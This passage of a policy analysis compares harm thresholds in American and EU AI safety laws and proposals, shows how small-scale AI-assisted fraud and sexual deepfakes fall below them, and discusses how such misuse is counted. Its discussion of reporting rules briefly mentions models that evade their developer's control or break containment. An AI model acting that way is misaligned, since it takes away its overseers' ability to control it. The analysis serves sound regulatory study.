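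Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The definition doesn't require the impact to come from a single incident, so a provider or regulator may consider the total effect of many small harms.

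The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples of what to consider include economic security and intimate images made without consent. The Code treats speed and difficulty of reversal as features that contribute to a systemic risk, not as requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out slow, repairable harm, but such harm can therefore be in scope in Europe if a company identifies it as systemic.

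The EU's rules on reporting use a different term, "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
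- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death counts as a serious incident, even if the cause is indirect. Under the Code, a provider has ten days to report a death and two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition has no rule for adding incidents together, so it is unclear whether ten thousand losses, each too small to be "serious", would together count as a serious incident.

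### Where the fraud trade drops out

The invented fraud trade, with its 400,000 thefts and $2 billion in losses a year, shows which words do the excluding.

In the three American states, the trade falls outside the law even if its losses exceed $1 billion. The laws cover theft, expressly including theft by false pretence in California, but only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. These thieves choose their victims, direct the conversations and collect the money, so the trade does not meet that condition. Deleting the words "single incident" would therefore not bring it under the laws.

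Suppose the thieves hand the whole business to AI agents, which find the victims, talk to them and move the money with nobody watching. The conduct now qualifies, but the harm is too small. The average theft is still only $5,000, so lowering the threshold from $1 billion to $100 million would make no difference, and even a $10,000 threshold would exclude it.

Much then depends on the word "incident", which none of the three states defines. If one gang launched one group of agents that carried out all 400,000 thefts, a state attorney general could argue that this was a single incident costing $2 billion. That argument would be much weaker if the thefts were carried out by thousands of gangs that had never met.

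The model must also have materially contributed to the loss. All three laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that only reproduces a well-known scam letter adds little, whereas an imitation of a particular customer's daughter is much harder to find elsewhere.

In Europe the size of the trade is less of an obstacle, because $2 billion a year might count as a significant impact on the market. It is harder to tell whether the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It probably isn't if an older model writes the same letters, but the provider has a weaker excuse for leaving fraud out if only the newest models can hold thousands of convincing conversations at once. The Code's description of harmful manipulation covers deception and personalised targeting of large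 populations, which fits mass fraud fairly well, although its mention of democratic processes suggests the drafters had something else in mind.

| Test | California, New York and Illinois | EU, systemic risk | EU, serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Fails while people direct the thefts; passes if AI agents act unsupervised | Could pass, as manipulation or as another risk the provider identifies | Could pass as harm to property |
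| Size | Fails: $5,000 against more than $1 billion | No figure; $2 billion a year might be significant | No figure; the harm must be "serious" |
| Adding incidents | Not allowed, though one gang's operation might count as one incident | Nothing prevents it | No rule for it |
| Causation | The model must materially contribute | The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities | The AI system must lead to the harm, directly or indirectly |

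A drafter would have to change at least two clauses, those on human oversight and single incidents, to bring the original trade within the American laws. In Europe, a regulator could partly cover the trade without new legislation by telling providers to treat mass fraud as a systemic risk. It would then have to defend that view against a provider who points to older models.

### Where the 50 people and the $1 billion came from

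California's first attempt, SB 1047 of 2024, defined "critical harm" mainly as mass casualties, without specifying a number, or at least $500 million in damage. It also allowed some incidents to be counted together, because the damage could come from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts to propose something else.

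In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then amended SB 53 to include the group's findings. A later California Assembly analysis called the amended bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The enacted law doubled SB 1047's threshold for property damage and replaced "mass casualties" with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

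The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. When Hochul and the sponsors adopted California's wording, they also adopted its lower casualty threshold.

Neither legislature explained these numbers in its findings. California's legislators mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but don't say why the line falls at 50 people or $1 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and an industry that wanted them higher. His account is plausible, and it implies that the figures reflect what each side could get in 2025 more than any estimate of harm.

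Three states' laws and two federal proposals now contain these figures. Most of these texts were copied from California's, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures correctly mark where catastrophe begins.

### Anthropic's AEGIS draft

One of the federal proposals comes from a developer, Anthropic, which circulated a draft bill called the AEGIS Act among congressional offices in autumn 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the bill, drawing on reporting by Politico, which obtained the text. Under the bill, independent evaluators would examine the largest developers and their models, and would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about any "imminent enumerated risk". The developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

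An enumerated risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and it would have to threaten either over 50 deaths or serious injuries or a loss above $1 billion. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control. Theft and extortion are on California's list but do not appear in this account of the draft. Fraud carried out entirely by AI agents would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, however much money the agents took, unless they also broke into computers.

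The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia for an order to stop a model. The draft would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In these areas, New York's new office might recommend a lower figure or ask for more reports. If Congress adopted a $1 billion trigger and overrode those rules, states would lose an obvious way to try a lower trigger.

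Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics, and Mowshowitz reproduced the reply with his own objections. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the threshold figures "directly from existing standards in California law" and that they did not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible.

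His first point explains where the numbers came from but doesn't justify their new use. In California the figures determine which risks a company must plan for, publish and report, while in the AEGIS draft they also determine when a court may stop a model. A high threshold is easier to defend for court orders, because stopping a model is much more drastic than requiring a report. A legislature could sensibly keep $1 billion for court orders and choose a far lower figure for reports.

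Cimino's second point is true of liability, since the draft preserves the states' common law on it. The point is harder to reconcile with the clause that bars other agencies from suspending a model. That clause may be narrower than it sounds, because Cimino says elsewhere in the reply that the court procedure would not replace national security powers or export controls.

Mowshowitz accepts that the thresholds were always a compromise, but argues that circumstances have changed. He thinks any reasonable person would expect a company to have to report the Hugging Face attack, although it came nowhere near $1 billion or 50 deaths. Cimino's partial answer is that the draft would require a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. He mentions no minimum loss for this duty. So Anthropic was willing to set a low reporting trigger for models that escape control.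 That trigger would not help with fraud, because a model that writes a swindler's letters never leaves its developer's control.

Cimino and Mowshowitz disagree more sharply about the court order. Cimino wants judges to act quickly, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but also wants a meaningful standard of proof because the power to halt a model could be abused. Mowshowitz answers that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that a court can issue a temporary order in workplace cases without notifying the company. Stopping the model first matters less for fraud, because a few weeks in court would allow more thefts but would not usually make the harm irreversible.

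Cimino said Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a company's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz still found the bargain unacceptable because Anthropic had said that only a very strong federal standard should override state law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" in comments reported by CNA, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

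### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, gives the same figures and single-incident rule. The bill also covers help with a cyber weapon that is not otherwise publicly available, which California's definition does not. An attack that a person directs with a model's help would therefore count, whereas California requires the model to act unsupervised. The bill makes no such change for theft, so the invented trade would still not count, for the same reason as in California.

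The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also contains a test under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles Karnofsky's principle that the benefits of safeguards should outweigh their drawbacks. But the bill's test can count small gains to millions of customers as benefits, while it counts only catastrophes as harms. If a model saved 400,000 people $1,000 each, the test would count a $400 million benefit. If the model also helped thieves take $5,000 from each of another 400,000 people,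 the test would not count the $2 billion loss.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that developers would do this weighing themselves, despite their strong incentive to release their models. It also criticises the bill for overriding state law without an expiry date.

The Senate draft may have no harm figure. In September, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar about a "duty of care". Under it, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models, and a ban on states enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

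A duty of care can cover small, repeated harm, because what counts as reasonable may depend on how often the harm occurs and how cheaply a company could prevent it. However, Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. The senators' remarks suggest a narrow purpose, since Thune spoke of "more consequential threats" and Klobuchar of the "greatest risks". If the final text limited the duty to catastrophic risk, it would again not cover fraud.

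None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. A September copy of LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows the bill, H.R. 9925, still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft.

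*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the elections of 3 November. They will take control in January, which changes who will write the next version. Unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Cruz told reporters that he hoped both parties would find common ground "on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Schumer's spokeswoman promised legislation on a wider set of subjects, including serious risks to consumers. Her wording could cover fraud more easily than Cruz's, though it is only a statement of intent.

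Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that Democrats will press for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of those rules uncertain. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described him in December as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry.

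## Check which other rules cover misuse below the trigger

Fraud that falls outside California's SB 53 is still theft in California. Judging whether a high trigger leaves a gap therefore requires knowing which other rules apply to the same misuse, and there may be many. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems, though the media called them all "AI legislation".

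It is easier to start from one kind of misuse and ask, for each rule that might apply, who must act (the model's developer or someone else), what evidence they need, and whether an outsider can find out if they acted.

### Usage policies and account bans

A usage policy lists what a developer's customers may not do with its models. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on such policies for concerns that their frameworks leave out. Developers enforce these policies with software that scans for signs of abuse and staff who close accounts. Some also have threat-intelligence teams, which look for organised groups working across many accounts and publish some of what they find.

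The developer can see a thief's requests, which the police and the banks cannot, and it can close his account without proving anything in court. It is also best placed to notice when the users of several accounts each request one piece of the same ransomware.

However, a usage policy binds the customer, not the company. It lets the company close the swindler's account but usually doesn't require it to look for him. His victims are not parties to the agreement, so the company breaks no promise to them if it misses him. A regulator might punish a company for lying about its enforcement, but a company could comply by admitting that it enforces very little. Outsiders can't tell how many cases a company missed, because they see only the ones it publishes.

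A ban also requires an account that the developer can close. When a developer publishes a model's weights, a thief can run the model on his own computer without an account. He can also undo its training to refuse harmful requests, as Karnofsky noted in his Carnegie Endowment paper.

### Fraud law and the suppliers of tools

Outsiders can check criminal prosecutions more easily than account bans, because a prosecutor has to identify the offender and prove the crime, usually in public. But a developer that supplied the AI tool without knowing about the crime normally commits no offence.

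In March 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, finalised a rule against impersonating a business or a government body. It also proposed a clause covering suppliers, which would have forbidden anyone to provide goods or services if they knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use them for impersonation. A voice-cloning company that ignored repeated complaints about thieves using its product might well have broken it. Commenters called the clause overbroad, and the FTC decided in December 2024 not to proceed with it, according to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Public Comment On Whether To Update Rule On Impersonation* (2026).

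Many offenders are also out of the law's reach. *Young Men Were Sextorted*, from Money Talks News, reports that foreign scammers routinely commit financial sextortion, threatening to publish sexual images of victims unless the victims pay. The article also reports that an Ohio company, Digital Forensics Corporation, offered to get the images removed for between $1,499 and $20,000. The FTC alleges that the company often didn't do so and defrauded customers of more than $60 million over three years. A court order stopped the company from operating, but it didn't stop the blackmailers abroad.

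### Two laws on intimate images

Legislators have gone further on sexual images made or shared without consent. The American and European laws place the duty on different people.

The US Take It Down Act, in full effect since 19 May 2026, penalises anyone who knowingly shares or threatens to share such an image, including a deepfake. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a guide by a law firm that represents victims, says online platforms must also have a process for removing the images. According to an FTC notice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a platform has 48 hours from the victim's request to remove the image and its copies, and the victim can report a platform that doesn't. Newsroom America reported that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the law took full effect.

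A victim can check whether a website has met this duty by timing the removal, which few rules in this section allow. But she has to know that the picture exists, and the law firm warns that this is hard to find out. The Act places the removal duty on the website that hosts the picture, so the developer of the model that made it has no such duty unless it also runs a covered platform.

The EU placed a duty on the developer by amending the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 and covers "nudifier" apps built for the purpose. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, it also covers a general system if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus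 on AI has been published* adds that the ban applies to deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system professionally, only when they use it specifically to make this material. Purely personal users are not deployers, so a schoolboy who uses a nudifier app on a classmate's photograph probably falls under national criminal law instead.

This trigger sets no minimum number of victims or sum of money. A provider can violate the ban before anyone is harmed, because the trigger is a foreseeable kind of harm combined with missing safeguards. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, wanted to ban the technology itself instead of reprimanding platforms, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, similarly said that taking content down after the damage is not enough,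 as quoted in Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026).

Outsiders can partly check whether a provider complies. A researcher can upload her own photograph and see what the system does with it, though in many countries she can't lawfully run the same test for child abuse material. Individuals and organisations can complain to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, or go to court. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). €35 million is a large sum in this trade, since the American law firm puts the lifetime revenue of nudify apps at just over $122 million.

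Offenders abroad are a problem here too. Entrevue expects European authorities to struggle with services hosted outside the EU. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, thinks the ban will make such images harder to produce and should at least make large companies think more about protective measures.

### Platforms that carry the harm

A regulator that can't reach an app's maker may still reach the platforms that distribute it. On the day the EU's ban began to apply, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked how they stop nudifier apps from spreading and whether they had assessed the risks, including encouraging violence against women. The Commission can require the platforms to provide information that a victim or a journalist could not demand.

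American rules on scam advertisements are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the FTC asked the public whether platforms should have to prevent advertisements that impersonate banks, companies or government agencies. At that point it had proposed no rule text and imposed no new duty, according to National Law Review's *FTC Asks Whether Platform Ad Tools Fuel Impersonation Scams* (2026). It must also follow a slower procedure than ordinary rulemaking.

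The FTC's notice describes Medicare scams in which platforms had removed an average of 151 advertisements from each scam advertiser. Each removal correctly dealt with one advertisement, but the advertisers kept coming back. AI developers' account bans could fail in the same way if thieves can easily open new accounts.

### Liability suits

A court can hold the developer liable, but only if a victim sues and shows that the developer owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her loss.

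American courts have little settled law on this. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* points to two suits that might clarify it, Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI, both brought after teenagers killed themselves following intimate "relationships" with chatbots. In those cases the chatbot talked to the person who died, whereas in fraud a criminal uses the model to deceive the victim, so a developer can argue that the criminal caused the loss.

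Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, says in Harvard Gazette's *Where better than universities?* (2026) that opaque AI systems also make it harder for courts to establish proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability. A victim of fraud may not know which model, if any, the thief used.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, would make it easier to sue AI developers by classifying AI systems as products. Developers would be liable when their failure to take reasonable care was a proximate cause of harm, including emotional distress. The bill sets no minimum level of harm, but victims would still have to prove causation.

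An insurer that pays for small losses has a reason to demand better safeguards. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance can at most reduce accidents, because people can't insure themselves against the consequences of their own intentional attacks. An insurer might cover a developer's carelessness, but would have little reason to press for safeguards until courts began to hold developers liable for what thieves do.

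The table sets out the answers to the four questions.

| Rule | Who must act | Evidence needed | Duty on the model developer? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Nobody; the company may act | The company's own records | Only if it has promised to enforce the policy | Only the cases it publishes |
| Fraud and extortion law | The offender must refrain; police and prosecutors enforce | Identity and proof of the crime | Not for innocent supply | Largely, through court records |
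| Take It Down Act | Sharers must refrain; platforms must remove images | For removal, a valid request | Only if it runs a covered platform | Yes, if the victim knows of the image |
| EU ban on intimate imagery | Providers and deployers | The purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards | Yes, before any harm | Partly, by testing the system |
| Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines | Risk assessments and answers to the Commission | Not merely for making a model | Mainly the Commission |
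| Liability suit | The victim must sue | Duty, breach, causation and loss | Possibly, after the harm | Court records, unless the parties settle |

### Harm addressed at the company's discretion

Once the table is complete, a drafter can mark each kind of misuse "must", "may" or "nobody". "Must" means a rule obliges the developer to act. "May" means the developer can act but breaks no rule by doing nothing. "Nobody" means neither the developer nor anyone else can act effectively.

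In the hypothetical fraud trade, a US developer can close the thieves' accounts, but the rules described here do not require it to look for them. Since December, the EU has required developers to prevent sexual deepfakes. In the United States, platforms must remove them, but developers can generally choose whether to prevent them, although Minnesota has tried to go further. The propaganda office is harder to classify because its work may not break any law, but the developer can still ban its accounts.

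The clearest case of misuse that nobody covers is a blackmailer abroad who runs a downloaded model and sends his threats through private messages. He has no account with the developer, local police may not pursue him, and there is no website that the victim could ask to remove a picture. A lower trigger for closed models would not help the victim either. The developer could have helped only before it released the weights.

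A rule that a company "may" act against misuse can protect people quite well while the company has good staff and a reputation to defend. But in a bad year, the company can cut the team that enforces it. Critics who say this harm is ignored and any companies that say it is covered are both exaggerating.

### The case for catastrophic-only commitments

Holden Karnofsky makes this case concisely in his Carnegie Endowment paper, where he discusses the limitations of if-then commitments. He designed them mainly for areas where preventing harm is feasible and matters more than responding to it. He wrote that risks that build up over many smaller incidents may be too hard to foresee and "may best be handled by noticing and reacting". A catastrophe leaves less room to react. *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared*, a 2026 opinion article in The Progressive, warns that an AI catastrophe might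 not become apparent until it is too late to respond.

Karnofsky's reason is much weaker for misuse that is already happening, such as AI-assisted fraud in 2026, because nobody needs to foresee it. Someone also has to notice misuse and react to it, and a company could commit to that in advance.

Regulators' responses have been mixed so far. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for amending the AI Act contained no ban on nudifier apps. The Council, which represents the member states, added one in March 2026, and the ban applied by December. That is fast for legislation, although Entrevue traces the spread of these tools back to 2017. The FTC was aware of the fraud problem. In 2025 it received more than a million reports of imposter scams of all kinds, with nearly $3.5 billion in reported losses, but in September 2026 it was still asking what platforms should do.

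Another argument for reserving commitments for catastrophes is that courts can handle smaller harms. A developer can pay for a $5,000 loss, but one with $100 billion in assets that causes $500 billion in damage can pay at most a fifth of it. The threat of a lawsuit is then too weak to make the developer careful enough, so rules have to bind it in advance. This argument is sound for catastrophes but weaker than it seems for small harms, because a company that could afford to pay a victim may never have to.

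Let L be the victim's loss, p her chance of winning and c her cost of suing. If she can recover no more than her loss, a suit is worthwhile only when

p × L > c.

If she lost $5,000 and legal costs are $3,000 (both figures invented), she needs a better than 60% chance of winning for a lawsuit to be worthwhile. That is unlikely if she can't show which model the thief used. FTC figures suggest that typical losses are no larger, averaging less than $3,500 per report. If all 400,000 victims decide not to sue, the developer pays nothing towards losses of $2 billion. A class action could spread the legal costs, but a court might refuse to combine the claims of victims robbed by thousands of unconnected gangs using ten different models.

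Legislators may also reduce the role of the courts. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for mass harm if they met conditions such as publishing safety documents, according to *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American based partly on WIRED's reporting. Such a law would weaken liability for the largest harms without making it easier to sue over small ones.

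A narrow trigger is also clearer and easier to pass into law. Karnofsky points out that a specific dangerous capability gives testers something definite to test for and lets a company plan safeguards years ahead. However, some members of Congress objected to California's SB 1047 because it dealt with extreme misuse while largely ignoring deepfakes, discrimination and misinformation. An article in The Nation (2024) replied that this was no argument against regulating the risks the bill did address, since California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them on the other subjects.

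The reply is logically fair, since one law doesn't have to cover everything, but it isn't as reassuring. A bill that has only been introduced protects nobody, and only about one in eight state AI bills became law in 2025. The objection also shows that a narrow scope creates political problems.

A company that treats every fraud as a safety emergency may also respond more slowly to a real emergency. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying it had to "greatly ramp up hiring" in several teams to be ready for its next safety level in time, which suggests that one demanding trigger can redirect staff and money. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* raises the opposite concern, accusing AI executives of drawing attention away from present harm. The executives' motives don't determine whether a catastrophe is possible, but they are a reason not to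 let the companies alone decide how much attention each harm deserves.

Different people can watch for different harms. Gilbert + Tobin's *What does safe responsible AI really mean*, a law firm's summary of a policy paper, treats the choice between present and future risks as a problem of organisation. Existing agencies would learn to handle most near-term harms, and a new agency or task force would handle the rest. A company could divide the work similarly, with its fraud investigators acting on one trigger and its weapons testers on another.

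### When the other rules disappear

All these arguments depend on other rules covering the smaller harms. Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, can remove that coverage. In a March 2026 policy framework, the Trump administration called on the federal government to "preempt state AI laws", and Anthropic's AEGIS draft would override some of them.

How much a state would lose depends on the wording of the federal law. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes one proposal, GAAIA, that would block state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years but allow laws on their "deployment". A state could presumably still ban a nudifier service or make a website remove nudified pictures. But if it required developers to train models to refuse requests for such pictures, they could object that this was a law on development, and the state might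 be left with only the rules that apply after a model is built.

A federal law that covers only catastrophic misuse but broadly preempts state law can leave people less protected than they would be with no federal law. Anyone who defends such a law by saying that state law covers everything else should therefore read its preemption clause first.

### Regulating by type of harm

Critics of catastrophic triggers would start with harms people already suffer. Kasirzadeh proposes minimum safeguards for any AI system used where safety or rights are at stake. She would also create a confidential database of near misses, like aviation's, and expert bodies to audit models and publish warnings. She argues that lawmakers could then target failures they can observe without settling disputes about superintelligence. Showing results on near-term harm could also sustain support for work on the largest risks.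 Ajunwa says American law relies too heavily on suing after something horrible has happened, and wants more rules in place beforehand. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms, which any of these schemes would need.

Opponents of broad duties say they are vague and expensive. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, would rely on existing law first. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the AI LEAD Act would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products, at the expense of American leadership in AI. It doesn't estimate the cost, so readers can't weigh that cost against the harm the bill might prevent.

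The complaint about vagueness has better evidence. The FTC dropped its clause on suppliers after commenters called it overbroad. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. People have used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make nudified images. Masnick (2026), writing for the technology blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for nudifier apps or xAI, but considers the law "ridiculously overbroad" and expects it to fail on free-speech grounds. A badly drafted rule can be worse than no rule, because the company wins in court and the legislature has to start again.

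These examples are evidence against loose drafting more than against regulating by harm. The EU's ban defines the harm precisely, and excludes changes to an existing image that neither expose more of the body nor alter the sexual acts shown. But it is unclear what counts as a "reasonable and adequate" safety measure for a general image model. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

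## Count misuse that comes in small amounts

Nobody publishes a total count of AI misuse. Developers count accounts and groups, editors of incident databases count events, police count complaints, and researchers estimate numbers of victims and amounts of money. These figures cover overlapping activity in different units, so adding them produces a meaningless number.

One gang in the invented fraud trade commits 50,000 thefts of $5,000 each in a year. Suppose it opens 30 accounts with two developers, one newspaper writes about it, and one victim in seven complains to the police. The table shows how that year of crime would appear in different records.

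| Record | What it shows | What could double the figure with no extra theft |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' bans | 30 accounts | The gang opens new accounts after each ban |
| Threat reports | 1 criminal group | Both developers publish the case |
| Incident database | 1 entry | An editor lists two countries' victims separately |
| Police complaints | 7,100 complaints, $36 million | A publicity campaign persuades more victims to complain |
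| Survey of victims | 50,000 victims, $250 million | A new question leads people to count attempts as thefts |

There is no fixed rate for converting one of these figures into another. A trigger that depends on any of them needs a rule for distinguishing an increase in misuse from an improvement in counting.

### Bans and threat reports

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports on groups they caught misusing their products. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described a cyber-espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude to search databases and sort the results by their value as intelligence.

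These reports are good evidence of how criminals use AI, but not of how often they do. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they are unlikely to include a lone scammer with one account. They also can't see criminals who run downloaded models on their own computers. Misuse spread over several sessions or providers is harder to see because there may be no one who has the whole record.

A rise in bans is hard to interpret while the number of users is growing. Bengio and colleagues put that number at 700 million or more a week for the leading AI systems. If it doubled and the share of scammers stayed the same, developers would have twice as many scammers to ban, and there would be more victims.

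A developer could publish bans per million users to allow for this. It could also run the same detection program on a random sample of conversations every three months. The program would miss some misuse, but if it missed about the same share each time, a rise in what it found would probably mean that misuse had risen. Criminals might learn to avoid detection, so the developer would have to check the program's results against those of human reviewers from time to time.

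Some evidence that looks independent also comes from the companies. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks has grown since their 2025 edition, citing security analyses by AI companies. Their report therefore doesn't independently confirm the trend described in the companies' threat reports.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reports of harm linked to AI, mostly from the press. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically gathers news stories about AI incidents. Both can help a drafter discover kinds of misuse they hadn't thought of, but neither can measure how common each kind is.

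Incidents are hard to count partly because people disagree about what an incident is, so two careful editors could reach different totals from the same news. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms. It also cites the OECD's finding that regulators and databases differ on whether a near miss counts and whether anyone must actually have been harmed.

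Incidents vary even more in size. Gomez and colleagues treat a wave of sexual deepfakes as one incident, though it peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. An archive that gave one entry to this wave and one to a single forged picture would count them equally.

Press coverage also distorts the trend. Journalists tend to stop reporting a crime such as theft with a cloned voice once it is no longer new, so the number of entries could fall while the crime spreads. Ordinary fraud is the form of incremental misuse most likely to be missing from these records, because few of its victims lose enough to interest a journalist.

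### What victims report to the FBI

Police figures cover more of this ordinary crime. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime for the FBI, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up 17% from 859,532 in 2024. Losses rose 26%, from $16.6 billion to $20.877 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

The number of complaints differs from the number of victims because one person can file several complaints, and many people complain about attempts that cost them nothing. Only about 256,000 of the 2024 complaints, or three in ten, involved a loss of money, according to *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report from the research institute GovAI (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026).

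Dollar losses are also a poor measure of some harms. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025. People under 20 filed 11,316 of them and reported losses of $1.3 million, or about $115 per report. People aged 60 and over lost more than twenty times that. A trigger based only on money would give the least weight to the youngest victims, though they may suffer the most.

Ransomware victims reported only $32 million in losses, but the FBI warns that this total normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and that some organisations give no figure.

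The number of complaints and the amount lost can also move in opposite directions. Among people aged 60 and over, complaints of extortion fell from 12,618 in 2024 to 9,111 in 2025, while losses more than doubled to $54 million. The same group's complaints of phishing (messages that pretend to come from a legitimate company) rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Criminals may well have sent more messages, but a seventeenfold increase in two years suggests that the way people report phishing or the way the FBI sorts complaints also changed.

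### The FBI's label for AI

The FBI's 2025 report includes a separate count of AI-related complaints. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

The FBI counts a complaint as "AI related" if it mentions AI. This includes many cases that a drafter would want to count, such as fake videos of celebrities recommending an investment. It could also include frauds in which the criminals used no AI but claimed to be selling shares in an AI company. This matters because investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%.

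The label must also miss many cases, because a victim who received a fluent letter usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The FBI compares the $632 million with more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud of all kinds, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the gap would look the same if most of those criminals had used no AI.

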